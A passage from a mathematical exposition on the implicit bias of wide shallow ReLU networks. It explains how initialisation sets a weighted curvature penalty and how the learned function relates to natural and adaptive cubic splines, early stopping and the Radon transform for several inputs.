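so the learned function is a weighted sum of $m$ fixed curves, one for each data point. Every kernel of this kind comes with a norm on functions. For a sum like this one, the squared norm is $\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \lambda_j K(x_i, x_j)$, which is also what $\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2]$ works out to. The fit with the smallest weight change is therefore the fit with the smallest kernel norm. Zhang and colleagues had already described the implicit bias in this form.

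The kernel norm includes the cost of the straight line, and it is available for networks with several inputs. Its drawback is that it is hard to picture. The definition does not reveal which functions have a small norm, whereas the curvature integral does. Jin and Montúfar's Theorem 39 connects the two. For functions that are perpendicular to all straight lines, in the sense of the kernel's own inner product,

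$$\|f\|_K^2 = \int_S \frac{f''(x)^2}{\zeta(x)}\,dx .$$

Differentiating the kernel also gives the shape of the solution. If left-facing and right-facing units are equally common at each breakpoint and have input weights of the same sizes, the second derivative of $K(x_j, x)$ with respect to $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\zeta(x)\,|x - x_j|$. It follows that

$$f''(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\zeta(x) \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_j\, |x - x_j| .$$

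The ratio $f''/\zeta$ is continuous and piecewise linear, with breakpoints only at the data points. Wherever $\zeta$ is constant, $f''$ is piecewise linear too, and $f$ is a cubic polynomial between neighbouring data points. Leaving the line free adds the conditions $\sum_j \lambda_j = 0$ and $\sum_j \lambda_j x_j = 0$. These make the sum zero beyond the outermost data points, where $f$ must be straight.

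For the points $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, with input weights of $\pm 1$, breakpoints spread evenly from −2 to 2 and a free line, the coefficients $\lambda_j$ are $-12$, $24$ and $-12$. The curvature is $-3$ at the middle point and rises linearly to zero at the outer points. At $x = 0.5$ the curve equals 0.6875, compared with 0.5 for the tent and 0.75 for the parabola. Its squared curvature integrates to 6, and dividing by $\zeta = 1/4$ gives 24. The squared kernel norm is also 24, because with a free line it reduces to $\sum_j \lambda_j y_j = 24 \times 1$.

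### The earlier theorem and its missing factor

Williams and colleagues had derived a similar formula from the kernel in 2019. By their Theorem 5, if only the output weights are trained, from values near zero and in the limit of infinite width, the learned function minimises $\int f''(x)^2/\nu(x)\,dx$ among the functions that fit the data.

Their proof begins with units that share a single input weight. Taylor's formula,

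$$f(x) = \int \max(0,\; x - u)\, f''(u)\,du ,$$

expresses a function as a combination of hinges, with its own second derivative as the recipe. The proof then divides the curvature among units with different input weights as cheaply as possible. This form of Taylor's formula holds only if the function and its slope are both zero at one end of the range of breakpoints. Liang and Montúfar point out that the theorem therefore covers only functions with particular boundary conditions. The straight line drops out of the result because the proof has fixed it in advance, whereas Jin and Montúfar leave it free.

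The weight $\nu$ also contains a slip. In the notation used here, the published formula is

$$\nu(x) = \int |w|\, p_{w,b}(w, -wx)\,dw ,$$

which is the density of breakpoints without the mean squared input weight. Jin and Montúfar report a minor error in the description and attribute it to a typo in the computation. The error enters when the proof rescales from biases to breakpoints: a factor that should be $1/|w|^3$ appears as $1/|w|$. Correcting it turns $\nu$ into $\zeta$.

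The slip is harmless when the mean squared input weight is the same at every breakpoint, because multiplying the whole penalty by a constant does not change which function minimizes it. It matters for normally distributed weights and biases, because a breakpoint $-b/w$ far from zero usually belongs to a unit with a small input weight. Units with distant breakpoints are therefore weaker as well as rarer. If weights and biases both have variance 1, the penalty for the same bending is 25 times as large at $x = 2$ as at $x = 0$, but the uncorrected formula gives a factor of only 5.

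## How the initial weights decide where the function bends

The curvature penalty $1/\zeta(x)$ depends only on how the initial input weights and biases are distributed. Two equally wide networks can learn different curves from the same data because their first layers were initialized from different distributions. Jin and Montúfar calculated $\zeta$ for three common distributions, each with independent weights and biases.

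### Penalties for common initialisations

In the simplest case, the input weights are $1$ or $-1$ and the biases are uniform between $-a_b$ and $a_b$. The breakpoints are then uniform on the same interval, and $\zeta(x) = 1/(2a_b)$ throughout it. The three-point example used this case with $a_b = 2$, so $\zeta = 1/4$.

If the input weights are also uniform, between $-a_w$ and $a_w$, the joint density is $1/(4a_wa_b)$ on a rectangle. A unit with input weight $w$ can switch at $x$ only if the bias it needs, $-wx$, lies in the allowed range. When $|x| \le a_b/a_w$, every input weight meets this condition, so the integral $\int |w|^3 p_{w,b}(w,-wx)\,dw$ does not depend on $x$. Farther out, only units with small input weights can switch. The result is

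$$\zeta(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a_w^3}{8a_b} & \text{if } |x| \le a_b/a_w,\\[2mm] \dfrac{a_b^3}{8a_w x^4} & \text{if } |x| > a_b/a_w. \end{cases}$$

For data between $-I$ and $I$, the penalty is constant if $a_b/a_w \ge I$. By default, the PyTorch library draws weights and biases from the same interval, so its penalty is constant only between −1 and 1. At $x = 2$, the penalty for the same curvature is 16 times as large. This helps explain why, as Heiss and colleagues warn, a network can end up far from the ordinary spline if its user ignores the rule of thumb of scaling inputs to between −1 and 1.

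For Gaussian weights and biases with standard deviations $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$, the product of the two densities along the line $b = -wx$ is again a Gaussian curve in $w$. Its third absolute moment gives

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{r^3}{(r^2 + x^2)^2}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_w}.$$

The penalty is proportional to $(1 + x^2/r^2)^2$, so its shape depends only on the ratio $r$ of the two spreads. With $r = 1$, the penalty at $x = 2$ is 25 times the penalty at $x = 0$, as found above. Reducing the variance of the biases from 1 to 0.1 raises this factor to 1,681. With $r = 10$, the penalty at $x = 2$ is only 8% larger than at $x = 0$, so a wide spread of biases makes the Gaussian penalty almost constant over the data.

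If all the biases start at zero, every breakpoint is at $x = 0$, and a network that trains only its output weights can bend only there. The breakpoints then have no density, so the theorem does not apply.

### Choosing the penalty

The initialization can also be chosen to produce a particular penalty $\varrho(x)$, positive everywhere. Jin and Montúfar show that it is enough to draw the breakpoints $c$ with density proportional to $1/\varrho(x)$, draw the input weights $w$ independently of them, and set the biases to $b = -wc$. The mean squared input weight is then the same at every breakpoint, so $\zeta$ is proportional to the breakpoint density.

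The construction requires only that $1/\varrho$ have a finite integral, since a density must integrate to 1. This rules out a constant penalty on the whole line but allows one on any bounded interval. The theorem on the wide-network limit also requires the biases to have finite fourth moments, which breakpoints with very heavy tails would violate.

Jin and Montúfar suggest first using the data to estimate where the target function bends sharply, then placing more breakpoints there. They present this as an idea for future experiments. It would put prior knowledge about the function into the initial weights without changing the training procedure.

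### The shape of the solution

The kernel formula showed that $f''/\zeta$ is a straight line between neighbouring data points when left-facing and right-facing units are balanced. If the straight-line part of $f$ is left free, this holds for any mix of units. Let $g$ be any smooth function that is zero at every data point. Adding a small multiple of $g$ to $f$ keeps the fit, so it must not lower the penalty, which requires

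$$\int \frac{f''(x)\,g''(x)}{\zeta(x)}\,dx = 0 .$$

Integrating by parts twice in each gap between data points moves both derivatives from $g''$ onto $f''/\zeta$. Since $g$ is arbitrary there, the second derivative of $f''/\zeta$ must be zero. The boundary terms must also vanish, so $f''/\zeta$ is continuous at the data points and zero at the outermost ones.

If $\zeta$ is constant, the function is a cubic between each pair of neighboring data points. For $m$ data points there are $m-1$ cubics with four coefficients each, so there are $4(m-1)$ unknowns. Passing through the data gives $2(m-1)$ equations, matching slopes and curvatures at the interior points gives $2(m-2)$, and zero curvature at the two ends gives the last two. The solution to these $4(m-1)$ equations is the natural cubic spline. When $\zeta$ varies, the solution is a *spatially adaptive* spline. A linear system still determines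 it, but its pieces are usually not cubics.

In the three-point example with constant $\zeta$, the curvature rises linearly from $-3$ at the middle point to zero at the outer ones, so $f''(x) = -3(1-|x|)$. By symmetry the slope at 0 is zero, and integrating twice from there gives

$$f(x) = 1 - 1.5x^2 + 0.5|x|^3 \quad\text{for } -1 \le x \le 1 .$$

Outside the data, the curve continues as straight lines with slopes 1.5 and $-1.5$. Its squared curvature integrates to 6, compared with 8 for the parabola and infinity for the tent. The parabola's integral is larger than the curve's because the parabola bends as much near the ends as in the middle, and a bend near an end does little to lift the middle point above the outer two.

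With Gaussian weights and biases of variance 1, the same steps give a different formula:

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{(1+|x|)\arctan|x| - |x|}{\pi/2 - 1} \quad\text{for } -1 \le x \le 1 .$$

The table compares these solutions with the one for a smaller bias variance, always with the straight line left free.

| Initial weights and biases | Curvature at the middle point | Value at ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant $\zeta$ | −3.00 | 0.688 |
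| Gaussian, both variances 1 | −3.50 | 0.658 |
| Gaussian, bias variance 0.1 | −5.88 | 0.585 |
| Limit as the bias variance goes to 0 | unbounded | 0.500 |

As the biases shrink, the breakpoints gather near zero and the learned curve approaches the tent. The result can therefore fairly be called smooth only if breakpoints are reasonably common wherever the data require a bend. In Jin and Montúfar's plots for five data points, the curve likewise bends most where $\zeta$ peaks and is nearly straight where $\zeta$ is small.

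A penalty that varies also makes the curve's shape depend on where the data lie. If the three points move two units to the right, to $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,0)$, a constant penalty gives the same curve shifted by two units. The unit-variance Gaussian penalty gives a lopsided curve, which equals 0.85 at $x = 1.5$ but only 0.59 at $x = 2.5$, and bends most sharply near 1.55 instead of at the middle point. The data are still symmetric, but the penalty on bending is smaller on the side nearer zero, so most of the bending happens there.

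### How straight pieces form a smooth curve

A finite network approximates the smooth predicted curve with straight pieces that meet at corners. With 1,000 units and evenly spaced breakpoints from −2 to 2, the corners are 0.004 apart. To follow the cubic solution, the slope must change by about $-0.012$ at each corner near zero. Each straight piece then differs from the curve by at most about 0.000006. The slope changes become smaller towards $x = \pm 1$, and units with breakpoints outside the range of the data do not change at all if adding a straight line does not increase the norm being minimized.

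In a real network, the breakpoints are random, so the gaps between them vary, and neighbouring units have different input weights. Heiss and colleagues plotted a trained network's slope changes both individually and averaged over nearby breakpoints, and found that neighbouring breakpoints shared the curvature evenly on average. They also proved that, with the ridge penalty they study, both the network's values and its slope converge to those of the limiting spline.

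### Experiments on width

Jin and Montúfar ran their five-point experiment, with inputs from −2 to 2, under three initialisations:

- input weights uniform on $[-1,1]$ and biases uniform on $[-2,2]$, which just meets the condition for a constant penalty over these data;
- weights and biases both Gaussian with variance 1;
- Gaussian weights with variance 1 and biases with variance 0.1.

Antisymmetric initialisation made the initial function zero. Each training step used all the data, and training stopped once the loss changed by no more than $10^{-8}$ between consecutive steps. The networks pictured for the Gaussian initialisations had 20, 80, 320 and 1,280 units.

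The largest gap between the trained function and the predicted one shrank roughly like $n^{-1/2}$, as the theorem predicts. At this rate, the gap should be about eight times smaller with 1,280 units than with 20. A larger data set with larger networks gave a similar result, and Montúfar shows networks of up to 10,240 units for the uniform initialisation. These results are good evidence for the rate on small one-input problems when the network starts as the zero function. The agreement does not extend to every set of labels, since adding a steep straight line to the labels left a small gap that stopped shrinking beyond 1,280 units.

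### The curve during training

The theorem describes the end of training, but a similar description holds approximately along the way. Let the step size be $\eta = \bar\eta/n$, with half the sum of squared errors as the loss, and let the initial function be zero. Jin and Montúfar argue that after $t$ steps the network is close to the function $h$ that minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(h(x_j)-y_j\big)^2 + \frac{1}{\bar\eta\,t}\int \frac{h''(x)^2}{\zeta(x)}\,dx .$$

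The solution is a *smoothing spline*, which balances errors at the data points against curvature. It therefore does not have to pass through the data. The weight on curvature shrinks like $1/t$, so the function starts close to a straight line and bends until it fits every point. If the initial function $f_0$ is not zero, $h'' - f_0''$ replaces $h''$.

The argument builds on Christopher Bishop's 1995 comparison of early stopping with ridge regression. The ridge penalty here is $c$ times the sum of squared weights. Along an eigenvector of the matrix $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, gradient descent fits about $1 - e^{-\eta t\lambda}$ of the data's component after $t$ small steps, while ridge regression fits $\lambda/(\lambda + c)$. With $c = 1/(\eta t)$, the two fractions agree when $\eta t\lambda$ is very small or very large. The translation derived for the final fit then turns the ridge penalty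 on the weights into a curvature penalty.

In between, the agreement is looser. The fractions differ by as much as 0.20, near $\eta t\lambda = 2.5$, with gradient descent ahead. The three-point example shows the effect. Suppose $\zeta = 1/4$ and the straight line always has its best value. Both methods start from the horizontal line at height $1/3$ and then pass through the curves

$$\frac{1-d}{3} + d\,\big(1 - 1.5x^2 + 0.5|x|^3\big),$$

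where $d$ grows from 0 to 1. For gradient descent $d = 1 - e^{-\bar\eta t/36}$, and for the smoothing spline $d = \bar\eta t/(\bar\eta t + 36)$. At $\bar\eta t = 36$ they have reached 63% and 50% of the full bend, and at $\bar\eta t = 90$ they have reached 92% and 71%. In this example they differ only in speed, because three points leave just one direction that requires bending. With more points there are several eigenvalues, and the curves themselves can differ.

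Jin and Montúfar compared the two paths for a network of 2,000 units with Gaussian initial weights, using 20 functions from each path. They describe the paths as close but not equivalent, and say that both end at the same point in the limit of infinite width.

Broad patterns in the data generally have larger eigenvalues than patterns that alternate from point to point, so gradient descent fits the broad ones first. This is one form of *spectral bias*, the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies before high ones. It explains why stopping early can help with noisy labels. Much of the noise changes from one point to the next, and the network fits that part late.

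Montúfar gives an error rate for $m$ evenly spaced inputs, constant $\zeta$ and independent noise of fixed variance. Stopping training after a number of steps proportional to $m^{4/5}$ gives an expected squared error of order $m^{-4/5}$. With 32 times as much data, training should last 16 times as long, and the error should be about one-sixteenth as large.

His slides also bound the error for data without noise by a constant times the largest fourth derivative of the target times the fourth power of the widest gap between inputs. As written, this bound cannot hold for every target. The parabola $1 - x^2$ has a fourth derivative of zero, so the bound would be zero and the network would have to recover the parabola exactly from three points. The cubic solution misses it by 0.0625 at $x = 0.5$. The bound needs a further condition at the ends of the interval, such as requiring the target's curvature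 to be zero there, as the spline's is.

### Ridge regression and early stopping

Heiss and colleagues prove two theorems for their networks with a fixed random first layer. One relates ridge regression on the output weights to a spline, and the other relates gradient descent to ridge regression.

The spline theorem is for one input and ReLU units. It makes these assumptions:

- The breakpoints have a density that is zero outside a bounded region.
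- On that region, both the density and its reciprocal are uniformly continuous, which keeps the density away from zero.
- The distribution of input weights at a breakpoint changes continuously with the breakpoint's position, and the mean squared input weight is finite.
- The density is positive at $x = 0$, and the weights and biases have distributions symmetric about zero. (A more general version drops this assumption.)
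- The training loss is continuous in the function's values and slopes, and Lipschitz continuous for functions that do no worse than the zero function, with a small margin. Squared error qualifies, and so do some non-convex losses.

Let the ridge penalty be $\tilde\lambda = \lambda n\,\zeta(0)$. As $n$ grows, the network that minimises the loss plus $\tilde\lambda\sum_k a_k^2$ converges in probability to the function that minimises the loss plus $\lambda$ times an adapted curvature penalty. Its values and slopes converge uniformly on every bounded interval. The adapted penalty splits the function into a part made by right-facing units and a part made by left-facing ones. It penalises the weighted squared curvature of each part and requires each part to be zero on the side where its units are off. These boundary conditions distinguish the result from an ordinary smoothing spline.

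The first assumption holds for input weights of $\pm1$ with uniform biases, but fails for Gaussian weights and for independent uniform weights and biases, because an input weight close to zero can put a breakpoint arbitrarily far away. Heiss and colleagues expect that the assumption can be weakened considerably, and their experiment uses uniform weights that violate it.

Their second theorem requires squared error but allows any number of inputs and any fixed width. The output weights start at zero, and training runs with infinitely small steps for a time $T$. As $T$ goes to infinity, the difference between the trained network and the ridge solution with $\tilde\lambda = 1/T$ goes to zero. Both approach the minimum-norm fit, so the theorem shows that they have the same limit but does not bound their difference at any finite $T$.

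For early stopping they therefore propose a more careful match. At time $T$ they find the eigenvalue whose component training is changing fastest, and choose the ridge penalty that fits the same fraction of that component. This gives

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{1}{2T(e-1)} .$$

The rule replaces the earlier $c = 1/(\eta t)$ with about $0.58/(\eta t)$, which reduces the largest difference between the two fractions from 0.20 to 0.11. The match is still approximate because no single ridge penalty reproduces an exponential at every eigenvalue.

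The test used 16 evenly spaced points of $\sin(\pi x)$ between −1 and 1, with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $1/8$. The network had 4,096 units, with first-layer weights and biases drawn uniformly from $[-0.05, 0.05]$. It was trained for 32,768 steps of size $1/2048$, for a total training time of $T = 16$, and the matching ridge penalty was about 0.018. The trained network, the ridge network and the ordinary smoothing spline almost coincided between −1 and 1, the interval on which these initial weights give a constant penalty. Far outside this interval, the three curves separated, with the trained network between the other two.

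### Other activation functions

The squared second derivative appears because the second derivative of a ReLU is a single spike. Jin and Montúfar extend the result to other activation functions $\phi$ with two properties. Some linear differential operator $L$ must turn $\phi$ into a spike, and $\phi$ must be homogeneous of some degree $k$, meaning that $\phi(sz) = s^k\phi(z)$ for every positive $s$. The learned function then minimises

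$$\int \frac{\big(Lf(x)\big)^2}{\zeta(x)}\,dx, \qquad \zeta(x) = p(x)\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{2k}\mid x\big],$$

among functions that fit the data, again for a zero initial function. Functions for which $Lf = 0$ are free, as straight lines are for ReLU.

Applying the formula to the three-point example with constant $\zeta$, when only the output weights train, gives the following curves:

| Activation | What the penalty squares | Pieces between data points | Curve on $[-1,1]$ |
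|---|---|---|---|
| Step function ($k=0$) | $f'$ | straight lines | $1-\lvert x\rvert$ |
| ReLU ($k=1$) | $f''$ | cubics | $1-1.5x^2+0.5\lvert x\rvert^3$ |
| Half the squared ReLU ($k=2$) | $f'''$ | polynomials of degree 5 | $1-x^2$ |

The parabola has a penalty of 8 with ReLU units but 0 in the last row, where every quadratic has zero penalty. The activation also changes how strongly the initial weights affect the result. With Gaussian weights and biases of variance 1, the penalty at $x = 2$ is 5 times the penalty at 0 for step functions, 25 times for ReLU and 125 times for the squared ReLU. This extension does not cover sigmoid and tanh units because they are not homogeneous.

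## Slopes, offsets and why the learned function is often not a cubic spline

The calculation that gives the natural cubic spline assumes that adding a straight line to the function leaves the penalty unchanged. But an ordinary ReLU network produces slopes and offsets with its hidden units, and the output-weight changes this requires count toward the total that the smallest-change rule minimizes.

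With equal step sizes, gradient descent hardly uses the constant $b_0$ to raise or lower the whole curve. It does this almost entirely through the units, because that requires a smaller sum of squared changes. For 1,000 units with input weights of $\pm1$ and biases spread evenly from −2 to 2, raising the curve by $v$ through the units adds $3v^2/1000$ to the sum, by a formula derived below. Moving $b_0$ by $v$ adds $v^2$.

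### Two ways to make the line free

Jin and Montúfar avoid the problem in their main theorem by changing the data. They prove that there are numbers $u$ and $v$ such that a network trained on the labels $y_j - ux_j - v$ learns the function with the least weighted squared curvature. These numbers come from solving the version of the minimization in which the line is free, so a user doesn't know them before training. Liang and Montúfar call the adjustment intractable. In practice, Jin and Montúfar suggest fitting a line to the data by linear regression and training on the residuals.

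The other way is a direct connection $ux + v$ from input to output, whose weights need a much larger step size than the others. If a weight's step size is $r$ times as large as the others', its squared change is divided by $r$ in the quantity that gradient descent minimises. In the network of 1,000 units, fitting a constant with $v$ adds less to this quantity than fitting it with the units only when $r$ exceeds about 333, and it adds almost nothing only when $r$ is many times larger than that.

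### Splitting the weight changes

Liang and Montúfar instead calculate how much the line adds to the norm being minimized. They assume that input weights are $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and that the biases are distributed symmetrically about zero. For any breakpoint, units active to its left are then as common as units active to its right.

Suppose the output weights of such a pair change by $\delta$ and $\delta'$. Let $e = (\delta+\delta')/2$ be the even part of the change and $o = (\delta-\delta')/2$ the odd part. With $z = wx + b$,

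$$\delta\max(0,z) + \delta'\max(0,-z) = e\,|z| + o\,z, \qquad \delta^2 + \delta'^2 = 2e^2 + 2o^2 .$$

The even part makes a V with its corner at the breakpoint, and the odd part makes a straight line. Their squared norms add without a cross term. For changes of 3 and 1, for instance, $e = 2$ and $o = 1$, and the total squared norm of 10 splits into 8 and 2.

The same split works for a whole network in the limit of infinite width. The even parts form a network of absolute-value units, which produces all the curvature at the cost already derived. The odd parts add up to a single line $ux + v$. Many odd changes produce the same line, and the cheapest is $2uw + 2vb/\mathbb{E}[b^2]$ for a unit with input weight $w$ and bias $b$, in the scaled units used before. Its cost is

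$$4u^2 + \frac{4v^2}{\mathbb{E}[b^2]} .$$

For biases uniform on $[-2,2]$, the mean squared bias is $4/3$, so the cost is $4u^2 + 3v^2$.

The numbers $u$ and $v$ can be read off the graph. The function follows one straight line to the left of all the breakpoints and another to the right. The V-shaped units' contributions to these two lines are negatives of each other, so the average of the two lines, each extended across the whole axis, is $ux + v$.

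### The full objective

Theorem 2 of Liang and Montúfar puts these costs together. Let $h$ be the difference between the trained function and the initial function $f_0$, and let $p$ be the density of the biases, which here is also the density of the breakpoints. As the width grows, $h$ approaches the solution of

$$\min_h \int \frac{h''(x)^2}{p(x)}\,dx + \big(h'(+\infty) + h'(-\infty)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}\left(\int h''(x)\,|x|\,dx - 2h(0)\right)^2$$

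subject to $h(x_j) = y_j - f_0(x_j)$ at every data point. The theorem covers mirror flow, a family of training methods that includes gradient descent with very small steps. It gives no rate of convergence.

The slope term, $(h'(+\infty)+h'(-\infty))^2$, equals $4u^2$ and is zero when the two end slopes are equal and opposite. It can make the network learn a curved function even when the data lie on a straight line, as the points $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ do. With biases uniform on $[-2,2]$, the line $y = x$ has no curvature but has a total penalty of 4. The network instead learns a function with a total penalty of 2.4, whose slope is 1.05 at the middle point and drops to 0.6 beyond $x = \pm2$.

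The last term, the offset term, equals $4v^2/\mathbb{E}[b^2]$. If all the biases lie between $-B$ and $B$, the expression inside its square is

$$B\big(h'(+\infty) - h'(-\infty)\big) - \big(h(B) + h(-B)\big).$$

It is zero when the curve's change in slope from left to right matches its height at $\pm B$. The slope therefore has to rise if the curve is above the horizontal axis at those points, which gives a U shape, and fall if the curve is below the axis there, which gives an upside-down U.

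### Adding a constant to every label

Suppose the data are now $(-1, c)$, $(0, 1+c)$ and $(1, c)$, so that $c = 0$ gives the running example. The natural cubic spline simply moves up by $c$. With biases uniform on $[-2,2]$, its curvature term stays at 24, and its slope term is zero because its end slopes are 1.5 and −1.5. Extended to $x = 0$, both end lines reach the height $1.5 + c$, so the offset term is

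$$\frac{(3+2c)^2}{4/3} .$$

This is zero only at $c = -1.5$. There the spline minimises all three terms, and the network learns it exactly. For any other $c$, a small change to the spline that still fits the data can reduce the offset term in proportion to the size of the change. The curvature and slope terms rise only with the square of the change, because the spline already minimises them. A small enough change therefore lowers the total, so the spline is not the learned function.

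The kernel formula gives the learned function for every $c$. Its curvature is $-3 - (3+2c)/21$ at the middle point and $2(3+2c)/21$ at the outer points. The curve continues to bend outside the data until $x = \pm2$, beyond which there are no breakpoints.

| Shift $c$ | Labels | Value at ±0.5, minus $c$ | Slope beyond $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.5 | −4.5, −3.5, −4.5 | 0.705 | −2.5 |
| −1.5 | −1.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 0.688 | −1.5 |
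| 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.679 | −1 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 3 | 0.661 | 0 |
| 10 | 10, 11, 10 | 0.619 | 2.33 |

Moderate shifts make little difference between the data points, but outside the range of the data they turn a falling line into a flat or rising one.

The effect can be large with ordinary units of measurement. Suppose the labels 0, 1 and 0 are temperatures in degrees Celsius. The network predicts 0.68 °C at $x = 0.5$. Converting the labels to kelvin before training, which adds 273.15 to each, and converting the prediction back afterwards gives −0.95 °C, which is lower than any of the measurements. Multiplying the labels by a constant doesn't cause this problem when the initial function is zero, because the learned function then scales by the same factor.

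Liang and Montúfar show the same behaviour in trained networks. They shifted one data set vertically to make five versions and trained a ReLU network on each with gradient descent. The networks had 4,860 hidden units, uniformly distributed biases, and output weights that started at zero. The five learned curves had very different shapes, whereas cubic splines through the same data would be vertical copies of one another. Curves through data above the horizontal axis were U-shaped, those through data below it were upside-down Us, and the end slopes were opposite, as the slope term predicts. The network matched the natural cubic spline only for particular data.

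### What earlier papers left out

Liang and Montúfar criticise three earlier papers for overlooking the line. The results of Williams and colleagues and Heiss and colleagues hold under the boundary conditions described above, although Heiss and colleagues write only of convergence to "the smooth spline interpolation" in their abstract.

Sahs and colleagues state in their Corollary 4 that a network with uniformly spaced breakpoints learns the natural cubic spline as its width goes to infinity, with the curvature integral taken over the whole real line. Liang and Montúfar object that the paper makes an incorrect assumption about how the initial breakpoints behave in this limit. No probability distribution can spread breakpoints evenly over an infinite line. The corollary is closer to a statement about biases spread ever more widely, and in that limit the learned function does approach the spline,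 as shown below.

Sahs and colleagues had noticed that the usual formula for a spline includes a polynomial, here a straight line, which the formula for a ReLU network lacks. They connected this to residual networks, which have direct connections, but did not apply the observation to their corollary.

Their measurements fit the corrected theory but don't prove it. With a uniform initialisation and the largest initial weights they tried, trained networks had a root-mean-square distance of 0.050 from the natural cubic spline, compared with 0.210 from straight-line interpolation. The distance from the spline was 0.048 at a tenth of that weight scale, so increasing the weights tenfold didn't bring the networks closer to it. The missing slope and offset terms would leave a gap like this, but finite width could too.

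### When the cubic spline is exact or close

With a constant curvature penalty and an initial function of zero, the learned function is exactly the cubic spline when the spline's two end lines average to the horizontal axis. This requires both $u$ and $v$ to be zero, so it happens only for special data. For a symmetric initialisation, that average is also the unknown line in the theorem of Jin and Montúfar. Calculating this line requires computing the spline first.

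Linear regression gives a different line from the exact adjustment. In the running example with $c = 0$, regression subtracts the mean label, $1/3$, instead of 1.5. Training on the regression residuals reduces the error at $x = 0.5$ only from 0.009 to 0.007. But with $c = 10$, it reduces the error from 0.068 to 0.007, so regression is a useful precaution when the labels are far from zero.

Jin and Montúfar argue that the spline is usually a good description even without adjustment, because a network can fit a line with much smaller weight changes than it needs to fit a bend. Let $D$ be the squared weight change needed for the line, divided by that for the whole fit. They prove that the squared difference between the actual weight changes and those for the spline, divided by the same quantity, is at most $2\sqrt{D} + D$. In the running example $D$ is about 0.25, so the bound is 1.24, which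 is too loose to show whether the spline is a good description. The true value is 0.12.

Their experiments are more encouraging. They added various linear functions to the labels in one setting with a single input and two settings with two inputs. Even when $D$ was around 1, the relative squared difference between the two functions was only about 0.001, or roughly 3% before squaring. But they measured it only over the range of the data, where the effect is weakest, and divided by the size of the whole function, including the added line. At $c = 10$, for example, the error of 0.068 is about 7% of the arch's height but only 0.6% of the function's value at that point.

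They also found that $D$ is small when the labels have little linear trend, as measured by $R^2$, the share of the labels' variance that a straight line explains. But $R^2$ doesn't measure vertical shifts, since adding a constant to the labels leaves it unchanged. In the running example, $R^2$ is zero for every $c$, but $D$ reaches about 1.8 at $c = 10$. A steep trend matters too, since the line that left a lasting gap in their five-point experiment was $10x + 10$, and they expected a larger one to widen the gap.

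If absolute-value units replace the ReLU units, the learned function is still not the spline, although Liang and Montúfar prove that only the curvature term then remains. An absolute-value network cannot produce a separate line, so its two end lines must average to the horizontal axis. For the labels 0, 1 and 0, this constraint makes the absolute-value network's function differ more from the spline than the ReLU network's does. The absolute-value network's function equals 0.669 at $x = 0.5$ and has a slope of about −0.48 beyond $x = 2$.

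Spreading the initial biases more widely brings the learned function closer to the cubic spline. For biases uniform on $[-a, a]$, the curvature penalty grows in proportion to $a$, the penalty on a given slope stays the same, and the penalty on a given offset falls like $1/a^2$. Curvature therefore dominates when $a$ is large. In the running example with $c = 0$, increasing $a$ from 2 to 10 reduces the error at $x = 0.5$ from 0.009 to 0.00007. The slope far outside the data changes from −1 to −1.39, still short of the spline's −1.5. However, only a tenth of the breakpoints now lie between −1 and 1, instead of half, so the network needs about five times as many units to have the same number there.

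## Networks with several inputs

With one input, the curvature at $x$ comes only from the units with a breakpoint at $x$, and the translation from weights to curvature relied on this. With several inputs, units with many different directions contribute to the curvature at every point, and separating their contributions requires additional mathematics.

Let the input $x$ and the input weights $w_k$ be vectors with $d$ components, so unit $k$ computes $a_k\max(0, w_k\cdot x + b_k)$. Let $\theta_k = w_k/\|w_k\|$ be the direction of the input weights and $c_k = -b_k/\|w_k\|$ the offset. The unit switches where $\theta_k\cdot x = c_k$. With two inputs this is a straight line, and the unit's graph is like a sheet of paper folded along that line, level on one side and sloping on the other. With three inputs the fold is a plane, and in general it is a *hyperplane*. The slope perpendicular to the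 fold changes by $a_k\|w_k\|$, as it does at a breakpoint.

In a wide network with two inputs, fold lines of every direction pass near any given point. Many combinations of units could produce the same curvature there, so finding the strength of the folds along one line also requires knowing the curvature elsewhere.

### The Radon transform

The *Radon transform* of a function on the plane lists its total along every straight line. With more inputs, hyperplanes take the place of lines:

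$$\mathcal{R}f(\theta, c) = \int_{\theta\cdot x = c} f(x)\,ds(x).$$

A CT scanner measures such totals. *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning* (2025) describes the scanner as computing the Radon transform of the density in a slice of the patient.

Suppose all the density sits at the point $(1, 0)$. The line with direction $\theta = (\cos t, \sin t)$ and offset $c$ passes through this point only if $c = \cos t$. The Radon transform, plotted against $t$ and $c$, is therefore zero except along a cosine wave. Several points give several waves, and radiologists call the picture a sinogram.

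The *dual Radon transform*, or back-projection, goes the other way. It starts with a value $\beta(\theta, c)$ for every line and adds up the values of the lines through $x$:

$$\mathcal{R}^*\beta(x) = \int \beta(\theta,\, \theta\cdot x)\,d\theta .$$

Back-projecting the cosine wave does not return the single point. It draws every line through $(1, 0)$, and their combined density falls off like one over the distance from the point. A filter that strengthens fine detail removes this blur. (*The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning* calls it a low-pass filter, but it amplifies high frequencies.)

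The filter is a power of the *Laplacian* $\Delta f$, the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ in each input. Applying $-\Delta$ multiplies the part of $f$ with frequency vector $\xi$ by $\|\xi\|^2$. The *fractional Laplacian* $(-\Delta)^{r}$ multiplies it by $\|\xi\|^{2r}$ for any positive number $r$, so it acts like $2r$ derivatives. Removing the blur takes $d-1$ derivatives, or one in the plane ($d=2$).

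### Recovering the unit strengths

Use the scaled weight changes $\alpha$ from the one-input derivation, and let $p(\theta, c)$ be the density of directions and offsets among the initial units. The total strength of the folds with direction $\theta$ and offset $c$ is

$$\beta(\theta, c) = p(\theta, c)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\,\|w\| \;\big|\; \theta, c\big].$$

The Laplacian of a single unit is zero everywhere except on its fold. Adding up all the units gives, at each point $x$, the total strength of the folds through $x$:

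$$\Delta f(x) = \int \beta(\theta,\, \theta\cdot x)\,d\theta = \mathcal{R}^*\beta(x).$$

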